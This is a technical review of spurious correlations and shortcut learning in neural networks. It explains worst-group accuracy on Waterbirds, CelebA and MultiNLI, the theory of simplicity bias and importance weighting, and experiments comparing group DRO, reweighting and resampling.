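# Removing reliance on spurious correlations in neural networks: worst-group training and architectural approaches

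## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct label that holds in the training data, even though the feature is not what makes the label correct. For example, if nearly all the cows in a set of labeled training photographs stand on grass, a neural network can label most of them correctly by detecting grass, but it will then mislabel a cow on a beach. Such errors can be more harmful in medical imaging. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers in the images that differed from hospital to hospital. Because the markers correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, they predicted the diagnosis without showing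 anything about the lungs.

Researchers have studied reliance on spurious correlations under several names, including shortcut learning, group robustness and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Simplicity bias, another term, strictly refers to a suspected cause, the tendency of networks to learn easy features first and rely on them. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers mostly cite work that uses the same term they do.

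A core feature determines the label, while a spurious feature only predicts it in the training data. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the example of car recognition, where the body of the car is the core feature and the highway behind it is a spurious one, and nothing in ordinary training stops a model from using the highway alone. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) doubt that removing every such correlation is a good strategy, pointing out that grass is a common context for cows. Grass is decent evidence of a cow as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. Relying on it becomes a problem when they do not, or when errors on unusual cases matter out of proportion to their number.

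### Waterbirds

The standard test case is a set of doctored bird photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) started with an existing collection of photographs labelled with each bird's species and exact outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, puffins and mallards) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird, the core feature, and pasted it onto a new background, the spurious feature, which showed either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

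A group consists of all examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) tabulates their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Result if the classifier uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | all correct |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | all wrong |
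| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | all correct |

The correlation holds in the two large groups, which *Just Train Twice* (2021) and most other papers call majority groups, and fails in the two minority groups. Published group counts vary slightly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives 3,486 and 1,069 for the majority groups, with the total unchanged at 4,795. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, print the usual four numbers but assign them to the groups in reverse order.

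Unlike in the training set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set and the validation set, the held-out images researchers use to choose their settings. With the training proportions, the rare groups would have had too few test images to measure accuracy reliably. The team could balance the groups only because they controlled the backgrounds, and researchers can't create more rare cases this way in an ordinary dataset.

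### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A classifier that uses only the background, predicting waterbird for water and landbird for land, correctly labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. Its average accuracy, the usual measure, is therefore 95%, even though its accuracy on both minority groups is 0%.

Ordinary training rewards such a rule. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Sorting the examples by group shows what that average consists of:

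$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\sum_{g}p_g L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$ and $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data. On Waterbirds the shares are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 22.0% for waterbirds on water, 3.8% for landbirds on water and 1.2% for waterbirds on land, so complete failure on the last group adds very little to the average loss.

The averages in published tables behave the same way because of how they are calculated. On the evenly split test set, the background-only classifier would get 2,897 of 5,794 images right, or 50%, which would make its failure obvious. For Waterbirds, however, Sagawa and colleagues report a weighted average instead of this plain one. They weight the accuracy in each of the four groups by the group's share of the training set, to estimate how the network would do on data with the same mix. Under this weighting,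 the same predictions again score 95%.

The field has therefore settled on worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group when each is measured separately. The background-only classifier scores 0% on this measure. A plain average over the balanced test images would be a weaker safeguard, since a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would still score 89%.

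Real networks show the same gap in milder form. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with standard settings. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network classified essentially every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, so the failure appeared only on new images. The researchers also trained it with ERM under other settings. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3% throughout, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 6.7% after a single pass through the data to 63.7% after a wider search over settings. Comparing these networks by average accuracy would therefore have revealed almost nothing about their accuracy on the minority groups.

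*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) distinguishes worst-group accuracy from minority-group accuracy, because the smallest group is fixed by the data while the worst group depends on the method. A remedy can raise one group's accuracy while lowering another's. The same paper treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong indicator that a model relies on a spurious feature. But a group may also score badly because its images are hard to classify, or because it has very few training examples, sometimes only 56.

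### CelebA and MultiNLI

Most papers also use two datasets besides Waterbirds. The first, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces; the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Of its 162,770 training images, 71,629 show women who are not blond, 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. Some 98% of the men and three quarters of the women are not blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for either gender. A classifier that always answered "not blond" would score 85% on the training set and get every blond person wrong. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

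MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the network has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdsourcing introduced a correlation between contradiction and the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups. The smallest, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. About 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain one, so this shortcut can account for at most a small part of a network's accuracy. The gap between average accuracy (82.5%) and worst-group accuracy (65.7%) is correspondingly narrower.

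### Two families of remedy

One response is to change what training minimises. Reweighting keeps the sum over groups but multiplies each example's loss by $1/p_g$, so that all groups count equally. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises $\max_g L_g$, the loss of whichever group is currently worst off. Both methods need group labels, which on Waterbirds means a record of the background as well as the bird for every training image. When these labels are missing, *Just Train Twice* trains a first model, uses the examples it gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority groups, and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

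The other family changes the network. An image classifier usually has a backbone, the many layers that turn a photograph into a list of numbers called features, and a head, the final layer that turns the features into a prediction. A spurious correlation can affect either part. To distinguish the two, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM on their own version of Waterbirds, then tested them on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any minority examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The backbones had evidently captured what the birds look like, and the heads gave too much weight to the background. These networks had been pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, which may account for some of the bird features, but Kirichenko and colleagues also found core features in networks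 without pretraining, on other data.

Architectural remedies change this arrangement of backbone and head. Some add early exits, which allow a prediction from an intermediate layer, or gates, which are learned components that select which part of the network handles an input. Others search for a subnetwork that does not rely on the spurious feature, or divide the inputs among several parallel heads or subnetworks called experts. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, grow a tree of heads on one shared backbone. After each round of training, they send the examples that the current heads classify correctly to an "easy" branch and the misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, each with its own new head. The tree stays in place when the network is used. *Just Train Twice* also starts from the errors of an earlier model. According to Garg and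 colleagues, earlier methods use the errors to adjust the parameters and then discard the partition, while theirs builds it into the network.

The families overlap somewhat. New heads also need a training objective, and a method that retrains only the head on balanced data leaves the network's design unchanged. Such a method belongs to the first family because it changes the data and the loss.

### Kinds of evidence

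In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used simulated data to isolate the cause of the problem, which is rarely possible with photographs. Their groups differed only in how the label was paired with the spurious feature. When they replaced that feature with noise, larger models stopped doing worse on the worst group, so the feature was responsible for the harm. However, they simulated a simple classifier on random features, which does not show how far the finding carries over to deep networks.

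Controlled experiments on real networks, such as the one with grey backgrounds, come closer to practice. Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed is enough to locate a fault or show that a component of a method matters, but not to rank methods. By the same logic, an experiment that combines the two families needs four networks: one with neither remedy, one with each remedy alone, and one with both. If any of the four is missing, a gain from the combination may be due entirely to one of the remedies.

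Ranking methods requires comparing them under one protocol, with the same data, network and tuning effort, because reported baselines vary between papers. On the worst group of Waterbirds, ERM with a ResNet-50 gets 60.0% or 63.7% in the experiments of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, and 73.8% in those of Kirichenko and colleagues on very similar data. A difference that large could be mistaken for the effect of a new method. Delzer and Bender note that independent comparisons have often given mixed results, with ERM sometimes matching the methods meant to replace it. A common protocol has its own bias, however. Delzer and Bender apply group DRO to a network that is already biased, whereas its inventors train with it from the start, so Delzer and Bender's result for group DRO applies only to the version they tested.

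Researchers measure a method's drawbacks by its training time, its loss of average accuracy and the labels that people have to supply. These results are the easiest to check, though running times hold only for the hardware and code used.

Data from outside the standard tests, such as hospital images, can show whether a remedy works on correlations that researchers did not introduce themselves. However, researchers cannot change the background in such data to confirm what a network relies on, and the groups they have labelled may not be the ones on which it fails.

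## What theory says about the causes and the remedies

### Why networks learn the spurious feature

Researchers first used simplicity bias to explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that the same bias also makes networks brittle. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if low values of the feature mean one class and high values the other, and two if the classes alternate in three bands along the feature's range.

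They then proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer. Its input has a simple one-piece feature, a more complex three-band feature and many coordinates of pure noise. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. After training, the weights on the simple feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the complex one, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. This holds even when the classes lie much closer together on the simple feature, in which case the network's decision boundary ends up closer to the data than it needed to be.

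In experiments that went further than the theorem, they glued pictures of handwritten digits (zero or one) to photographs of vehicles (car or truck), so that both halves of the image predicted the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images left their outputs essentially unchanged, although one of the networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. In another test, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the complex features always did. Small networks still used the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy, even after a search over training settings. When they removed the simple feature, networks of the same sizes learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

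Simplicity bias causes reliance on spurious features, such as backgrounds, only if those features are simpler than the relevant ones, which Shah and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis. There is also no general definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on artificial datasets for this reason. Their own rigorous definition covers only networks with one hidden layer.

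A linear model shows how the strength of a feature and the imbalance of the data combine. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each $-1$ or $+1$, and they agree with probability $\alpha$. The input consists of two numbers, $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$, where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features. The spurious feature dominates learning when

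$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

If both weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to the first training step on each weight. Every example pushes the core weight in the same direction, but minority examples push the spurious weight in the opposite direction from majority examples, which scales its step by $2\alpha-1$. With $\alpha=0.95$, the spurious weight takes the larger first step if the spurious feature is more than about 11% stronger than the core feature.

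The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of a rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. A shortcut that fails on 5% of examples needs 5 corrections in 100 examples but 5,000 in 100,000, so with enough data, a longer rule that uses a complex feature and needs fewer corrections gives a shorter total. On partly synthetic data, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

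Balancing the groups would not remove every such problem. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm a group that is harder for the model to learn, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

### Why a larger network can rely on it more

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that making a network larger can lower its worst-group accuracy, even though a larger network might be expected to have room for both the spurious feature and the intended one. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with a reweighted loss. The narrowest reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy, while those wide enough to fit every training example fell below 40%, despite higher average accuracy. On Waterbirds, a small classifier on random features reached 73.4%, and those large enough to fit every example reached at most 57.6%. Without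 the reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

They explain this with a linear model whose input has a core feature, a spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\quad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\quad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\right)$$

The noise is unrelated to the label, but the classifier can use it to memorise examples. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can correct its prediction on one example by adding weight along that example's noise vector, with little effect on its other predictions. Each memorised example adds to the norm, the overall size of the weights $w$.

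Training favours a small norm. Among all classifiers that fit every training example with a fixed margin, logistic regression trained to convergence ends up at the one with the smallest norm (up to scale). A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all $n$ examples, because in this model the core feature is the noisier of the two. For large $N$, Sagawa and colleagues prove that

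$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where the $\gamma$'s are constants. If minority examples are rare enough, the spurious solution is smaller and training ends there. A model without noise features cannot memorise anything. It would have to get the minority examples wrong, which is expensive under reweighting, so it uses the core feature instead. More data does not help the large model here as it does in the compression account, because the number of exceptions to the core feature grows with the dataset too.

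In their main theorem, the large model's worst-group accuracy is at most one third, and the small model's is above three quarters. But the theorem assumes extreme conditions. At most one training example in 2,001 can belong to a minority group, compared with one in 20 on Waterbirds. There must also be at least 100 minority examples, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. The spurious feature must be almost free of noise. The theorem shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it would be on a real dataset. In simulations with less extreme imbalance, the effect still appeared when 10% of the examples were in minority groups, and it disappeared when the groups were balanced.

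### Why the worst-group objective can make no difference

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, but the original aim was broader: a low loss on any mixture of the groups that might turn up in the test data. If a mixture contains group $g$ in proportion $q_g$, its loss is $\sum_g q_g L_g$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and a mixture made up entirely of the worst group reaches that term. So

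$$\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g=\max_g L_g,$$

and guarding against every mixture comes down to guarding against the worst single group.

If the average training loss is zero, worst-group training cannot improve on it. Losses are never negative, so every group's loss must also be zero, and the network is already optimal for both the average and worst-group objectives. Nearly the same is true when the average loss is tiny. The average is the sum of $p_g L_g$ over the groups, so no group's loss can exceed the average divided by $p_g$. For the smallest group on Waterbirds, this bound is about 86 times the average, which is still negligible when the average is close enough to zero.

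Sagawa and colleagues observed this in their 2019 experiments on group DRO. With standard settings, group DRO fitted the training data almost perfectly, as ERM did, and its worst-group accuracy was no higher than ERM's on CelebA and only 0.7 points higher on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it reached 76.9%, about 17 points more than ERM. That difference is consistent with the argument, since many networks have almost no training loss and two training procedures can arrive at different ones. The objective reliably makes a difference only if training stops short of a perfect fit, for instance because large weights are strongly penalized or training is stopped early.

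Group DRO adjusts the weights of the groups during training. Fixing good weights in advance would be simpler. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), suitable fixed weights exist, but finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so suitable fixed weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex counterexample with two training examples and a single parameter. The best solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

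### How loss weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with loss weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but the effect then faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images that a network labelled as dogs.

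The cause lies in the shape of the usual classification loss, which falls off exponentially. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its output. If an example has margin $m$ (how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary) and the scale is $s$, its loss is about $e^{-sm}$. Multiplying that by a weight $v$ gives

$$v\,e^{-sm}=e^{-(sm-\ln v)}.$$

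On Waterbirds, the largest ratio between two such weights is about 62, and $\ln 62$ is about 4.1. As $s$ grows, subtracting 4.1 from $sm$ matters less. A linear classifier ends up at the boundary with the largest margin, which depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that the classifier can fit without error. Their bound on the distance from the final boundary shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ training steps, and the weights affect only the constant factor. Halving the bound reached after a thousand steps therefore means training for a million. In a training run of ordinary length, the weights may still matter a great deal.

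*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem also affects weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. The clearest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each training step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example, so any reweighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero ends at the same parameters as ERM. The result holds approximately for extremely wide networks, provided the weights settle at positive values. A penalty on the parameters can help only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

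There are several ways around these results. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the exponential loss with one that falls off as a power of the margin. Under such a loss, an importance weight acts like dividing the margin by a constant, and this effect does not fade as margins grow. Importance weights also keep their influence when the classifier cannot fit all the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this case by retraining only the last layer of a network, with fewer parameters than examples. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large network parameters restored part of the importance weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

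Unlike giving majority examples less weight, discarding them removes points that determine the largest-margin boundary and, in the norm argument, reduces the norm needed to fit the data using the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, about 10 points more than the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. This is good evidence for their explanation, because both methods balance the groups, but under that explanation only discarding should work in a large model.

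### What a first model's mistakes reveal

Garg and colleagues work out how well a first model's mistakes should approximate the minority groups. Let $r$ be the probability that the spurious feature agrees with the label, and suppose the first model predicts the label indicated by the spurious feature on all but a fraction $e$ of examples.

On majority examples the spurious feature points to the right label, so the model errs only when it departs from the feature, with probability $e$. On minority examples the feature points to the wrong label, and the model errs with probability $1-e$. Majority mistakes therefore make up a fraction $er$ of all examples and minority mistakes a fraction $(1-e)(1-r)$. The minority share of the mistakes is

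$$\frac{(1-e)(1-r)}{er+(1-e)(1-r)}.$$

With 10,000 examples, $r=0.95$ and $e=0.02$, the model gets 490 of the 500 minority examples and 190 of the 9,500 majority examples wrong. Minority examples are 72% of the mistakes, though they are 5% of the data.

The result depends heavily on $e$. At $e=0.05$ the share falls to 50%, and at $e=0.10$ to 32%. Nearly all of this drop comes from mistakes on the majority groups, which are so large that even a small error rate adds many majority examples to the list. Getting some minority examples right lowers the share much less. If the first model got a quarter of them right and the majority error rate stayed at 2%, the share would be 66%. A useful first model therefore has to be nearly perfect on the majority and poor on the minority. This state may last for only part of training, since a network that goes on to fit every training example leaves the list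 empty.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) depends on the same premise. The method uses a first model to split the training data into artificial environments. The split is guaranteed to be the sharpest possible only if that model relies solely on the spurious feature. Ordinary training comes close to producing such a model on handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. On Waterbirds, the first model used both the bird and the background, so the guarantee no longer applied, although the split was still useful.

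### The case for separate heads

Garg and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to separate two kinds of examples within the network itself: easy ones, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and hard ones, where it does not. They argue that if the best classifiers for the two subgroups differ, any single classifier must do worse on one subgroup than two specialized classifiers would. They call the difference in worst-group error the gap.

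This is too strong as a general statement. Suppose the specialist for the hard subgroup errs on 10% of that subgroup and 5% of the easy one, while the specialist for the easy subgroup errs on 1% of it. Although the two specialists differ, using the hard subgroup's specialist for everything gives a worst-group error of 10%, the same as using each specialist on its own subgroup. The general proof shows only that the gap cannot be negative.

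Garg and colleagues do prove a positive gap in one model. It has a spurious feature centred on $+\mu_s$ or $-\mu_s$ according to the spurious attribute, and a core feature centred on $+\mu_c$ or $-\mu_c$ according to the label, both with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The easy specialist adds the two features, weighted by $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$. The hard specialist does the same with the sign of the spurious feature reversed. Each has an error rate of $\Phi(-\sqrt{\mu_s^2+\mu_c^2})$ on its own subgroup, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a single linear classifier, any weight on the spurious feature that helps one subgroup hurts the other. The best compromise is to ignore the feature, which gives an error rate of $\Phi(-\mu_c)$ on both. The gap is therefore

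$$\Delta=\Phi(-\mu_c)-\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\mu_s^2+\mu_c^2}\right).$$

With $\mu_s=2$ and $\mu_c=1$, the single classifier errs on 15.9% of examples and the specialists on 1.3%, a gap of 14.6 points.

The comparison assumes that every input reaches the right specialist. If a hard example is sent to the easy specialist instead, it is misclassified 91% of the time. More importantly, whether an input is easy or hard depends on whether its spurious feature agrees with its label, which the network has to predict. In this example, the sign of the spurious feature gives the correct attribute 97.7% of the time, so knowing whether an input is easy or hard would almost certainly give its label.

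No network can close the gap in this model. A network's worst-group error is at least as high as its average error on an equal mix of easy and hard examples. In such a mix, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time and carries no information about it, so the best possible prediction uses only the core feature and is wrong 15.9% of the time. No function of the input, including a tree or a set of gated experts, can therefore have a worst-group error below 15.9%. Garg and colleagues write that separate heads remove the gap, but the specialists have a low error rate because the subgroup is known in advance.

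A more modest argument for separate heads remains. Garg and colleagues concede that a single classifier could in principle do well on both subgroups by using core features, but add that simplicity bias keeps ordinary training from finding it. Separate heads might make such a classifier easier to find, though only experiments can settle this because it depends on how training behaves.

### Why the training data are not enough

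Every remedy so far relies on something besides the inputs and their labels, and *ZIN* (2022) proves that this is unavoidable. Suppose that two features each agree with the label in 90% of a set of photographs. The first may be the animal and the second the scenery, or the other way round, and both cases can produce the same data. A method given only those data must produce the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The theorem states that for any distribution of inputs and labels, another process generates the same distribution with different core and spurious features.

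Group labels directly provide the information needed to distinguish the spurious feature from the core one. A record of each example's environment, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, can also provide it if the spurious correlation varies between environments and the core one does not. Methods that learn from a first model's mistakes replace the labels with the assumption that the spurious feature is easier to learn. If the core feature is easier, the mistakes will mostly be examples in which that feature is unclear or the label is wrong. Giving these examples more weight can push the second model towards the spurious feature.

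Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trains networks to extract a wider range of features and reports that this overcomes spurious correlations in simple settings, without special assumptions about the task, loss or architecture. This is compatible with the impossibility result, because a network can learn more of the features that are present, but identifying which ones are reliable still requires outside information.

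### From these models to real networks

Most of these theorems concern linear classifiers, or inputs in which the core and spurious features are already separate numbers. A network trained on photographs has to construct both features from pixels. The result of Zhai and colleagues covers deep networks, but only ones so wide that they behave like linear models on features fixed at the start of training. Xu and colleagues also analyze nonlinear networks, but their conditions rule out bias terms, the constants that ordinary networks add at each layer.

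The linear analyses also omit pretraining, although it may be part of the reason Kirichenko and colleagues found most of the fault in the head rather than the backbone. Where the fault is mostly in the head, the linear results are most relevant to methods that retrain only the last layer. They are much less informative about how a different objective or arrangement of heads changes the features the backbone learns.

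## Experiments on worst-group training with known groups

Theory does not establish how much a worst-group objective improves a deep network trained on real photographs or text. The most direct experiments give the training procedure the correct group label for every training example and keep the network architecture fixed. Any difference in worst-group accuracy between two networks then comes from how training treated the groups. The networks never receive group labels as input, so they don't need them for new examples.

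### How group DRO works

Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, which amounts to minimising the loss on the worst mixture of the groups:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\,\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and the weights $q_g$ add up to 1. The right-hand side suggests an algorithm that alternates between shifting weight towards groups with a high loss and changing the parameters to lower the weighted loss.

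The weights could simply jump to whichever group is worst at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, so theirs moves the weights gradually. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the loss $\ell_g$ of each group in it.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
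4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.2. With a step size of 1, the multipliers are about 1.11, 2.46, 3.32 and 1.22, and the new weights are about 0.14, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.15. The gradient step then counts the worst group three times as much as the best one. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the worst group would hold about 95% of the weight. In practice, training lowers that group's loss, and other groups start to catch up in weight.

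Step sizes are usually smaller in practice. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) used 0.1, which in this example would raise the worst group's weight only from 0.25 to 0.27. Because the multiplications accumulate, after many steps from an equal start a group's weight is proportional to $e^{\eta S_g}$, where $S_g$ is the sum of its losses so far. A group that did badly early in training therefore keeps some of its extra weight for a while after its loss has fallen.

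Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the bound on the error takes four times as many steps. The evidence for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex, is experimental.

The gradual update may matter less than it first seemed. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) got about the same performance from an algorithm that shifts weight to the worst groups immediately. They attributed its earlier poor results to an implementation that averaged the losses within each group before weighting them, which gave individual examples from large groups too little weight.

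### Why it needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues introduced this algorithm in 2019 and tested it with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and with BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They tried two ways of preventing a near-perfect fit to the training data, which would leave a worst-group objective almost nothing to improve. The first was a stronger penalty on large parameters, 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The second was early stopping, after one pass through the data for images and three for text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

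| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy improves only when the penalty and group DRO are used together. It is 41.1% with neither, 37.8% with only the penalty, 41.1% with only group DRO, and 86.7% with both.

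Training accuracy explains the pattern. When a network trained with ERM cannot fit every example, it makes its errors in the small groups, where they barely raise the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 97.6% of the training images correctly on average but only 35.7% in its worst group, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly in its worst group. The penalty also narrowed the difference between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's worst-group accuracy carried over to new images.

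The early-stopping row makes the benefit of group DRO look larger than it is, because anyone trying to improve worst-group accuracy would train ERM for more than one pass. Compared with the best ERM result in the table, early-stopped group DRO improves worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy is one to four points lower than that of ERM with standard settings.

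The table is also better evidence about the objective than about the penalty. ERM and group DRO shared the same settings within each row, but when the researchers strengthened the penalty between rows, they also lowered the learning rate to keep training stable. The penalty did not help on every dataset, since none of the seven strengths they tried on MultiNLI clearly improved on using no penalty.

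### Allowing for small groups

Group DRO equalises training losses, but a small group usually loses more accuracy than a large one between training and test. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that depends on the number of training examples $n_g$ in each group:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

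The constant $C$ is a hyperparameter. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjusted losses of these two groups, the smallest and the largest, are equal only when the smallest group's original loss is about 0.23 lower. Under ERM the same correction would not affect training, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

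The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 examples, so the same $C$ adds only a fifth as much to its loss as on Waterbirds, and the penalty had already evened out the differences between groups.

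The square root comes from general bounds on how far training and test loss can differ. It is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for how varied a group is or how hard its images are to classify.

### Reweighting, resampling and discarding examples

Simpler ways to use group labels are to reweight the loss, discard majority examples, or resample, drawing examples from small groups more often. None of these methods requires weights that change during training.

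Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with resampling, which draws from every group with equal probability, and tuned the penalty and stopping point for each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with resampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. Resampling alone thus achieved most of the improvement over ERM. Group DRO's further gains of 3.4 and 5.6 points are not much larger than the sampling error, since the four accuracies for resampling and group DRO have standard deviations between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

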